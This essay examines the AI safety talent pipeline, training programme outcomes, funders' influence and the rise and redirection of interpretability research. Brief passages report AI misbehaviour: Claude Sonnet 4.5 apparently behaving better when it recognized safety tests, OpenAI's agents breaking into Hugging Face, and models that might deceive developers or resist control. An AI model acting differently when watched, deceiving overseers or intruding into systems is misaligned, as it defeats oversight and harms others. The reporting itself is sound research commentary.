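Critics of the board have objected most to employers it includes. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board completely. OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and had not given its team working on how to control superhuman AI the computing power it had promised. Arnold argued that a company with this record shouldn't get a steady supply of idealistic recruits, even for jobs with "safety" in the title, and that newcomers would take a listing as a sign that the job was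 good for the world.

Conor Barnes, who worked on the job board, replied that a listing doesn't endorse the employer. 80,000 Hours lists a job if it thinks the person hired could help with an important problem or gain useful skills, even if its staff disagree with the company's aims. It had already narrowed its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small part of the jobs the company advertised.

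80,000 Hours takes a similar position in its general advice on working at leading AI companies, which is to judge the role rather than the company. It considers these jobs an important option because some may be among the best ways to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it warns that some could do substantial harm and that people should probably avoid certain roles.

People who favour this policy point out that somebody has to make the most capable models safe, and that much of the work needs access to those models and the people building them. If everyone who worried about catastrophe refused these jobs, the companies would fill them with people who worried less. A safety researcher at one of these companies may also influence decisions that outsiders would only hear about later.

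Critics reply that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A respected safety team can make a company look more responsible than it is, and employees with valuable shares may find it hard to criticize the company or leave. These objections apply to good safety jobs as well as bad ones, so judging each role separately doesn't answer them.

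The two sides disagree partly about how much influence employees have, which is hard for an outsider to measure, and partly about what a job board is for. 80,000 Hours treats it as a list of opportunities for adults who can read the warnings. Arnold's argument is based on the assumption that many readers will follow the list without doing much research of their own, which seems more realistic for people at the start of their careers.

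Removing the listings would probably change less than either side suggests, because training programmes already connect newcomers with the companies. MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says that people in its megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. Applicants for autumn 2026 could also choose a stream at Meta's superintelligence lab. More than 200 people have been through the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, working on what Anthropic calls some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". Many of these fellows have spent months working with a possible employer before they look at a job board.

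## Do the training programmes work, and do they train the people who are needed?

Training programmes report good results. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a separate count by Christopher Clay, who also found about 80% among alumni of several technical and governance programmes but gave several reasons not to rely on that figure. For introductory courses, people often quote 37%, from BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course. To compare these figures, we need to know who responded, how long after the programme they answered, and what counted as success.

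| Follow-up | People counted | Time since the programme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, June 2026 | All 26 participants | None (last day) | 6 had full-time jobs in AI safety, all agreed before the course began |
| ARENA, February 2026 | All 29 participants | None (last day) | 4 were in hiring processes |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to answer | Up to about 3½ years | "50–80%+" at AI safety organizations |
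| MATS, 2024 | 72 alumni, 46% of the first four cohorts | Roughly 6 months to 2 years | 78% in alignment work (49% in jobs or internships, 29% independent) |
| BlueDot, 2024 | All 342 people offered places in 2022 | About 2 years | 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety |

### Who answered, and when

ARENA, the London bootcamp, surveys all its participants on the last day, when hardly any who needed a job could have found one. ARENA calls the June outcomes "an exceptional return", but it can't take credit for six jobs that participants had lined up before they arrived. Another six participants were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course or its host office, as did one of the four hiring processes that ARENA reported in February. Most of the other June participants were applying for jobs or planned to, so a survey a year later would be much more informative.

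ARENA has better evidence that people learn something. On a ten-point scale, the June participants' average confidence that they could build one standard kind of reinforcement learning agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five. The time saved varied by subject, and they thought the week on evaluating language models would have taken only 1.3 weeks alone. One participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, which suggests that this person would not have studied the material otherwise.

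MATS waited longer before surveying its alumni, but fewer people replied. The 2025 survey was voluntary, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. MATS counted 446 fellows in its call for summer 2026 applicants, so perhaps a quarter of its alumni answered. The employer figures also look unreliable. In MATS's breakdown by cohort, between 83% and 100% of each cohort work at AI safety organizations, which doesn't match the "50–80%+" in its summary. The same breakdown lists all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at frontier AI companies and 17 of them at AI safety organizations. Some jobs may count as both, but an error seems more likely.

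The 2024 survey is older but easier to interpret because MATS gave a response rate. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total. About 56 of the respondents said they worked on alignment, so the true rate was between 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were in the field, and 90%, if all of them were. If only jobs and internships count, the minimum falls to 22%. The true rate is probably well above these minimums, but quoting only "80%" leaves out how much depends on the missing people and on whether independent research counts. MATS also listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team. Only one of the three was in the published statistics, because the other two answered late.

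The 37% figure comes from BlueDot's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* and appears in the title of the LessWrong version, *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). The actual fraction is 123 of 342, or 36%. Eighteen of the 342 already worked on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them, so the increase was 105. Staff searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and sent out a survey in January 2024. People who ignored the survey therefore stayed in the total, which makes this a more demanding measure than MATS's. But staff had to judge what counted as AI safety work, and BlueDot had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may hardly have taken the course.

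BlueDot's later courses may have a lower rate. Across all its courses, 80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 people in full-time jobs out of more than 7,000, which is about 14%. Many of the 7,000 took a course recently and have had less time to find work. They also face more competition than people did in 2022, when MATS still accepted a third of its applicants.

### What would have happened anyway

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme trains 100 fellows at $40,000 each and 60 of them later work in the field. It has spent $4 million, or about $67,000 for each person who went on to work in the field. If 45 of the 60 would have worked in the field anyway, the programme added only 15 people, at about $267,000 each.

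Nobody can directly observe the 45 who would have got there anyway, and the cost per added person is very sensitive to that number. It would be $133,000 if the number were 30 and $800,000 if it were 55. A programme can report the same placement rate in all three cases.

The 45 may still have benefited. If they each started work six months sooner, the field gained 22.5 years of work, as much as the 15 added people do in their first 18 months. But some of the 60 may have taken jobs that other capable people would have got. In those cases, the field gained only the difference between the fellow and the next-best applicant.

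BlueDot tried to estimate how much difference its course made. Of the 105 people who entered the field, 20 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already wanted to work on AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them do so sooner and better. The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total, which is £1,200 for each of the 123 people in the field and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even if only 11 of the 20 entered the field because of the course, the cost was under £14,000 each.

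This is much cheaper than a fellowship, but some of these people probably went on to a fellowship that somebody else paid for. If BlueDot and MATS each claim to have added the same researcher to the field, their combined total will be too high.

In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS concluded that connections and validation mattered most, which is right only if the last three answers are added together, since skills were the most common single answer. Better skills increase what the field can do, but a stronger résumé may only change which applicant gets a job, unless it helps employers choose better or fill a post they would have left empty.

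MATS could measure its effect better by tracking the applicants it nearly accepted. It says 63 people whom mentors had ranked went on a waiting list for summer 2026. Two years of follow-up on them and the successful applicants would show how many of the 63 got into the field without MATS. The 63 were slightly weaker candidates on average, and some will get into a later cohort, but this comparison would still be better than asking alumni what they would have done without the programme.

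### A 2023 attempt to count research instead of people

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tried a more detailed approach in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as robustness to adversarial inputs. For each participant, the model calculates

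QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

over the next 60 years. Here *s* adjusts for the person's type of job and *a* for their ability. Inside the integral are time spent on research (*h*), the relevance of the subject (*r*), productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance of still being in AI (*q*). The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

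In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme teaches ten undergraduates who would otherwise have done nothing relevant to safety. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each, 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. With realistic adjustments, the results for actual programmes were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
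|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| The Center's own summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding an excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding an excellent PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

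The Center called its assumptions first-pass guesses and had not discussed the Atlas figures with that programme's main organizers. It did rate its own discontinued course poorly, which counts in its favour. But the results depend a lot on the weights. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of a scientist, so a programme would need to train 100 engineers to match one professor.

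The discount rate matters even more. The Center valued research a year from now at 20% less than research today, and thought 30% plausible, partly because early work can shape a small field. For someone who starts research in six years, a 20% discount leaves 26% of the value of their first year, while a 30% discount leaves 12%. The student group ranked first among the four student programmes at very high discount rates, because some of its members were already PhD students, but tied for last at very low rates. Anyone who expects advanced AI soon should prefer programmes whose participants can contribute almost immediately.

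### Too many researchers and too few of everyone else?

The Center's model counts only technical research, and most training programmes also favour research. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised*, Clay (2025) counted over 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who don't want to do research. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. In an earlier survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for.

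After a selective programme for school students, Clay had spent six months applying unsuccessfully for fellowships. The essay describes three ways the bias towards research reinforces itself. Fellowships reject people who might be mediocre researchers but excellent advocates or managers. Newcomers see mostly research programmes and conclude that research is the proper way into the field. Employers then treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment, even for jobs that don't involve research. For example, an employer hiring a senior people manager may prefer a MATS graduate who became a research manager to someone with an MBA and years of management experience who discovered AI safety later.

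An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the MATS graduate too, but for a different reason. They had taught researchers to manage people adequately, but could not give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. They added that commitment was easy to show and rarely decided whom they hired. A former civil servant agreed, and said they had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organization, but every student had dropped out.

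That is a good argument about managers of technical teams, but it applies much less to press officers, finance directors or people who brief legislators. The hiring manager conceded that people from technology backgrounds probably undervalue management and communication. The survey isn't conclusive evidence for Clay's side either, because it covered effective altruism in general.

Another commenter suggested that there are so few places to learn operations, the work of keeping an organization running, because organizations hesitate to give this work to beginners. A mishandled payroll or visa application can do real damage, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

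The evidence since then partly supports Clay, but some kinds of researcher are also in short supply. For example, MATS found a shortage of senior supervisors in its interviews with employers, published on the EA Forum. Organizations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and applicants can best show this by having worked with somebody the organization trusts. Academic references carry little weight because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

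Fellowships provide that kind of reference, but some employers told MATS that three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. MATS suggested that mentors complete a standard evaluation of each fellow. This would be easy, but it is less promising given the earlier finding that mentors' scores for different qualities mostly rise and fall together.

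*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies research managers as among the hardest people to find, even though a good one need not be a great researcher. Nearly half of the AI companies' positions on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, but very few programmes teach them. Only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants in AI safety, and they sometimes leave good opportunities unfunded because they lack time.

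### The case for more field-builders

The main argument for training more field-builders and managers is that someone who recruits and trains ten good researchers may contribute more than they could by doing research themselves, and that a head of operations can make it possible to hire several researchers. Programmes that have begun to act on this include the Generator Residency, which is for generalists, and MATS, which opened a founding and field-building track for autumn 2026.

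Recruiting people multiplies a field-builder's impact only if those people can find somewhere to work. If supervision is the bottleneck, persuading another hundred students to apply for fellowships mostly leads to more rejections. Bringing in five experienced managers, or starting an organization that can employ people, would help much more.

It is less clear that good field-builders are scarce. Generalist jobs reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes this partly to how much field-builders need to know about AI safety, and finds "close to no pools" of suitable people outside the community. When one reader questioned this, the post's author replied that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them. Another reader still found the claim astounding and suggested that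 employers may be looking in the wrong places. That seems at least as plausible, because large organizing movements are easy to find. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has been organizing people for 130 years and has about four million members, and labour, health and religious movements employ thousands of organizers.

The evidence that the field lacks founders is also weak. The same review found only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information, and no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising founders. It warned that much of what is known about the field's talent needs comes from MATS, Ryan Kidd and Coefficient Giving's staff. They are well placed to know, but they also run or fund the programmes that a talent shortage would justify expanding.

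### Experienced people who can't get in

Organizations say they have to choose between committed juniors and senior people who know little about AI safety. The senior people have trouble learning more without quitting their jobs, which makes the field hard for them to enter even if experience is what it lacks.

*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* traces where interested people drop out. It notes that students have time to watch videos and attend groups, while mid-career people have fewer chances to learn about the field. One commenter, who worked for a traditional grantmaker, had applied for a job at Coefficient Giving after seeing it on LinkedIn. Coefficient Giving sent a kind and detailed rejection but didn't suggest what to do next. A college classmate who happened to work there gave the commenter suggestions, and the commenter then took a BlueDot course. The commenter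 thought they would very probably have done nothing further without that classmate.

Part-time training is one way to reach people who can't train full-time. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a programme in Australia whose participants included full-time software engineers. Participants paid a bond of A$150 and got A$165 back if they attended at least 10 of 14 in-person sessions and finished a project. All 19 people who completed the programme answered the final survey, but the results leave out anyone who dropped out, so they may miss people who were too busy to finish.

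Intensive courses can attract senior people too. Twelve of ARENA's 26 participants in June 2026 had or were studying for doctorates, in fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. But most people with a mortgage and a demanding job can't take five weeks off. Location is another obstacle. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Europe, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people.

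### What rejection costs

MATS turned down or waitlisted 2,077 applicants for summer 2026, and ARENA had 571 applications for about 30 places. Many fellowships now accept under 3% of applicants. At those rates, programmes certainly reject some people who would have done well, especially since selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Oddly, many fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for. The remaining applicants may not be good enough, or the fellowships may be too confident in their ability to tell.

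Rejected applicants lose some of the time they spend applying. One applicant, yeedrag, took a three-hour work test for MATS and got no offer, but could reuse many of the general answers for other fellowships, which ask similar questions.

Repeat applicants to MATS do better in selection than first-time applicants. In summer 2026, according to MATS, mentors ranked 15.2% of the people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the mentors on the empirical track, the rates were 25.9% and 14.6%. That is still a large gap, although MATS concluded that mentors don't see the two groups very differently. Some of it must come from weaker applicants giving up after their first rejection, so the figures don't show whether a particular person should reapply.

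The field loses more when a good applicant leaves for something else. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* (2026) examined rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. Recommending BlueDot is good advice for beginners but frustrating for someone who has already taken several of its courses and narrowly missed a place at MATS.

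Some organizations send better rejection letters. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has seven versions for different situations and may invite overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and gives them $400 towards having their applications reviewed. Most organizations could at least tell people whether they had narrowly missed out, needed more training or had applied to the wrong track. Detailed feedback for everybody would take too much time, and in some countries it could create legal risks. Passing strong candidates on to other programmes would help more, but only if the programmes trust each other's judgement and have places left.

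### If AI does the junior work

Most programmes train people to run experiments on an existing research agenda, and AI is getting better at this. In MATS's interviews, organizations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They wanted more people who could choose good questions, notice when a result was wrong and direct AI systems. Senior engineers already got more from AI tools because they recognized badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone else then had to rewrite.

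MATS divides the roles into "iterators", who run experiments quickly, "connectors", who create new research agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage projects and people. Employers mostly wanted iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years. Employers also wanted more amplifiers, especially in policy, where much of the work is building relationships and explaining technical questions to officials.

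This strengthens the case against training ever more junior researchers, but it doesn't show that the field can stop training them. Today's senior researchers learned their judgement partly by doing the work that AI is taking over. If organizations hire only people who already have that judgement, they will need another way to train the next group. AI could ease the shortage of mentors by answering juniors' routine questions, or worsen it if senior researchers find it easier to direct AI agents than to supervise fellows.

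Courses are making small changes to what they teach. ARENA added material on AI control in 2026, and its participants most often asked for more on AI control, red-teaming, scalable oversight and working with coding agents. One participant questioned whether interpretability still deserved so much time. Even advice about current shortages can quickly become outdated. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* recommended more programmes in information security, but said their value would depend on how Anthropic's Mythos model changes the work.

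One reader asked how well MATS's 2024 predictions about talent needs had held up. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. His impression was that the three roles still made sense and that demand was shifting from iterators towards connectors. He suggested looking again in two years.

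## Do donors or forum discussions set the research agenda?

Training programmes mostly teach newcomers to work on problems that other people have chosen, and the choice often starts with a forum post. For example, *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* proposes technical AI governance, picks a few directions from an academic paper, and explains why the work matters and what someone could do in the first few months. A mentor can turn such a suggestion into a three-month project for a trainee. If the project goes well, a donor may pay for more of it, and an AI company that finds the results useful may hire people to continue.

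Donors sometimes fund researchers before they settle on a subject. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for its work on AI control. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and the FTX Future Fund, a foundation funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, added $6.6 million. Redwood had a formal research agenda on control only by 2023, after these donors had bet nearly $27 million on its people.

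### Donors take part in the discussion

Donors' staff read the forums, write for them, and sometimes go on to work for AI companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team that Open Philanthropy was building in 2019 to examine the beliefs behind its priorities. One early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Forum users argued for years about one of the team's reports, Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when advanced AI might arrive, which was based on comparisons with the computing done by brains and evolution. Joe Carlsmith later led the team, then left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude.

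Open Philanthropy's technical grantmakers aimed to do much more than choose among applications. *New roles on my team*, an old job notice from the group, says they wanted to work out which research could most reduce existential risk from AI, and to build "thriving fields in high priority research areas".

According to a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, a grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one part of a project and cut another, or make the second half of a grant depend on the results of the first. They can also write a plan for a new organization and look for founders. The former grantmaker spent about a third of their time on work other than grants, such as advising organizations and writing memos for the wider field. Early grants can greatly affect what people study. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, whose mentors have since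 chosen projects for hundreds of trainees.

Some funders also publish lists of what they want:

- Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered $40 million for technical research under five headings: attacks on AI models, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, "trust from first principles", and alternative approaches.
- Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a joint call with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe.
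- Thinking Machines named three areas for its computing credits: making open-weight models safer to release, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring and forecasting risk. The company releases open-weight models itself, so it has an obvious interest in the first.
- Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

These lists attract proposals, but they can't supply people able to do the work. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical grants for a year or two. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. More recently, 80,000 Hours warned that the shortage of grantmakers could keep much of the new money for AI safety from reaching anyone for years. When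 good proposals and people to judge them are both scarce, a researcher with a well-developed idea has a lot of influence over what donors fund.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has also moved into funding with a platform called Lightcone Commons. The platform helps donors find projects, split the cost with other donors, and defer to evaluators who vet the applications. The same organization therefore runs both the main forum for debating what to work on and a service that helps donors fund that work.

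### Who pays

Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to AI work between January 2024 and late 2025, or over $100 million a year. The next largest philanthropic funder, SFF, recommended about $34 million in 2025.

In July 2026 a LessWrong user published a database that covers many more funders. It has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including the founding of organizations, major papers and grants. The compiler looked for a first-hand source for each event and recorded the year, the people or organizations involved, the research area, any amount of money, and their own confidence in the entry. The database includes 79 grants worth a total of $764 million:

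| Funder | Recorded grants |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $177 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $39 million |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $37 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $20 million |
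| FTX Future Fund | $19 million |
| Everyone else | $76 million |

The amounts are not directly comparable. The Canadian figure is a five-year budget and the Australian one a four-year budget, while SFF's is what it gave out year by year. The Open Philanthropy figure covers only the grants that the compiler recorded individually. Open Philanthropy had given $304.5 million by 2024, according to its annual totals.

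The compiler keeps investors separate because they expect a profit. Five companies had raised about $268 million: Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer and Goodfire ($50 million each), Gray Swan ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). Goodfire works on interpretability, and the others mainly sell security for AI systems. Investors have good reason to favour problems that customers will soon pay to solve. That probably excludes much of the work on future systems that might resist human control.

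The staff of AI companies could become the largest donors. Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and that early employees could have their donations matched three to one. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the 5% is worth $75 billion, nearly a hundred times the total of all the grants in the database.

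It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic has said one possible use for the fund is dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but that figure covers every cause.

### FTX, and money tied to AI shares

The field suddenly lost a major donor, the FTX Future Fund, in November 2022. The fund had started making grants that February, and by August, according to the database, it had given $18.7 million to AI safety in grants that the compiler could identify, and perhaps $32 million in total. When FTX collapsed, the fund stopped paying, and some organizations had to return money they had already received.

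The database's "launch pledge" of about $160 million is roughly what the fund said it had committed to all its causes by September 2022. Contrasting it with the $18.7 million exaggerates the shortfall, because the two figures don't measure the same thing. Other donors made up for some of the loss. SFF's giving rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, though it may have had other reasons to give more.

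A fall in AI share prices could be harder to recover from, because it would affect many donors at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund co-founder Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Claude put the chance at 10%, and one of the people Chen consulted would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, also have a lot invested in AI.

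If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, its planned fund would shrink from $75 billion to $15 billion, which would still be a huge sum for this field. A smaller donor who had promised several years of grants might have to break those promises just as other donors were cutting back.

One of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter much, since money for safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is a good point if the shares fall for that reason, but they could also fall because a cheaper competitor took Anthropic's customers or, in Chen's own example, because the government shut Anthropic down in favour of another company's model. In those cases, the money for safety would disappear while AI kept advancing.

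Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives an example of work that depends on this money. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company asked Redwood to help investigate. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If more such funding comes from AI shares, the budgets for checking on AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' valuations.

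### Did the money or the research come first?

The database's compiler also compared the money for each research area with the number of papers on it. For this they searched the titles and abstracts of preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal publication, for keywords from 23 areas. They then calculated how far each area was from the average:

factor = (papers in the area / money for the area) / (all papers / all money)

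Interpretability had by far the highest factor, about 37. The compiler concludes that scientific attention to it far outpaced its funding, while governance funding outpaced governance publications. The compiler also concludes that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

The interpretability result depends on a very small grant total. The compiler found only $1.04 million in interpretability grants, or 0.15% of the $680 million they could assign to an area. If the average is based on that whole sum, a factor of 37 means that interpretability had about 5.6% of the papers. Another $5 million in interpretability grants would reduce the factor to about 6.

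Much more than $5 million could be missing. The individual grants leave out about $128 million of what Open Philanthropy gave. The largest category in the database, at $326 million, is field-building, which covers funds and fellowships. Grants to MATS therefore count towards field-building, even when a MATS fellow writes a paper that counts towards interpretability.

The comparison also excludes Goodfire's $50 million because it came from investors. If we add all five companies' venture capital, interpretability has $51 million out of about $948 million, or 5.4%, and the factor falls from 37 to about 1. Goodfire raised the money in 2025, so it can't have paid for earlier papers, but more than half of the interpretability preprints since 2020 are also from 2025.

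Grant records leave out almost all company spending. According to Bradley Olson, Anthropic says its interpretability research will continue inside the company, separately from the new fund. Companies would have had to spend about $37 million on interpretability to bring the factor down to 1 without Goodfire, enough to pay 15 researchers $500,000 a year for five years. Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have very probably spent more. They have also spent a lot on other areas, which would raise the average, so the true factor is unknown. But the factor of 37 doesn't show that interpretability was short of money.

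The governance result is more convincing. Recorded grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. That series seems to omit a five-year, $55 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Including it makes the growth much less steep but strengthens the claim that money came first. However, policy researchers often publish reports and briefings, which a search of preprints would miss, so some of the apparent delay may come from where they publish.

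The compiler's claim about governments depends on when one counts the money. The UK's £100 million (about $125 million) for its new institute was more than Open Philanthropy and SFF gave in 2023 (about $46 million and $42 million). But the institute's annual budget was closer to £50 million, or $62 million. Coefficient Giving actually spent over $100 million a year on AI, well above that budget, but the database has only about $28 million for its technical work in 2024 and no annual total for later years. Governments have become a major source of money since 2023, but they have probably not overtaken philanthropy.

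By contrast, evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, had no recorded grants before 2024 and then got about $97 million, two-thirds of it from the Canadian, Australian and European institutes. The compiler counted these institutes' entire budgets as evaluation funding, which exaggerates the jump. The evaluation group now called METR had started in 2022, so governments were taking up work that others had begun.

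Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew because companies needed it. Preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. RLHF started as a safety idea but became a standard way to turn a language model into a usable product, and most people now working on it probably don't think of it as safety research.

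Donors seem to have had the most influence on policy research and on how many people entered the field. AI companies have probably had more influence than donors on technical research, since they employ many of the mentors, control the best models and can hire whole teams. Forum discussions often supplied the ideas, but what happened to an idea depended largely on who would fund it.

### How interpretability became popular

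In March 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing *Circuits*, a series of articles that tried to explain how parts of an image-recognition network work. Olah went on to co-found Anthropic and lead its interpretability research. When Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, asked for alignment proposals in 2021, he wrote the request's section on interpretability, so a researcher at an AI company helped to write the donor's list of priorities.

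The argument for interpretability research was easy to understand. A model that wanted to deceive its developers could learn to give the right answers, but it might be unable to hide its reasoning from someone who could read its internal workings. The work also suited forums and short fellowships, because a student could study a small model on modest hardware and have something to post within weeks. Courses such as ARENA taught the basic methods.

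Interpretability preprints in the database rose from 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Robert Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. By January 2025, interpretability research had spread well beyond the forums. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a shared list of unsolved problems, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits, and universities including MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

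Critics had raised two kinds of objection by then. One was that researchers from the AI safety community were rediscovering existing methods. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described a divide between this community and the language-processing researchers who had studied the insides of models for years. One example of rediscovery is activation patching, which copies some of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. Forum users discussed it as a new tool, but language researchers had published closely related work in 2020 under the name "causal mediation analysis". Rediscovering a method wastes time, and newcomers may repeat mistakes that others have corrected.

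The other objection was that the research wasn't producing useful tools. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued on the Alignment Forum in 2023 that researchers should judge interpretability methods by whether they help engineers with real tasks, and that few methods had passed this test. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott went further in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that large models are complex systems, like weather or brains, which people can't expect to understand by tracing every part. They recommended studying broad patterns of activity across a whole model instead. Hendrycks had helped develop that approach, so he had an interest in the argument, but his objection doesn't depend on whether the approach works.

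### Two teams change direction

In early 2025, before the essay by Hendrycks and Hiscott came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests from users. Much of the field was using these extra networks to break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, in the hope that a person could understand each one. A linear probe, a much simpler and older method based on a single direction in the model's activity, worked better. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

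In December 2025 it announced a broader change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The researchers would instead work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well, choose the ones they were well placed to solve, and measure progress on "proxy tasks", testable stand-ins for the real problem. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

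In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda used an example from Anthropic. Researchers suspected that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognized them as tests. When they suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition and reran some tests, the model behaved somewhat worse. This was useful to know before releasing the model, and the researchers could learn it without a full account of how the model worked.

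Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts that people can understand. It now mainly wants results that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

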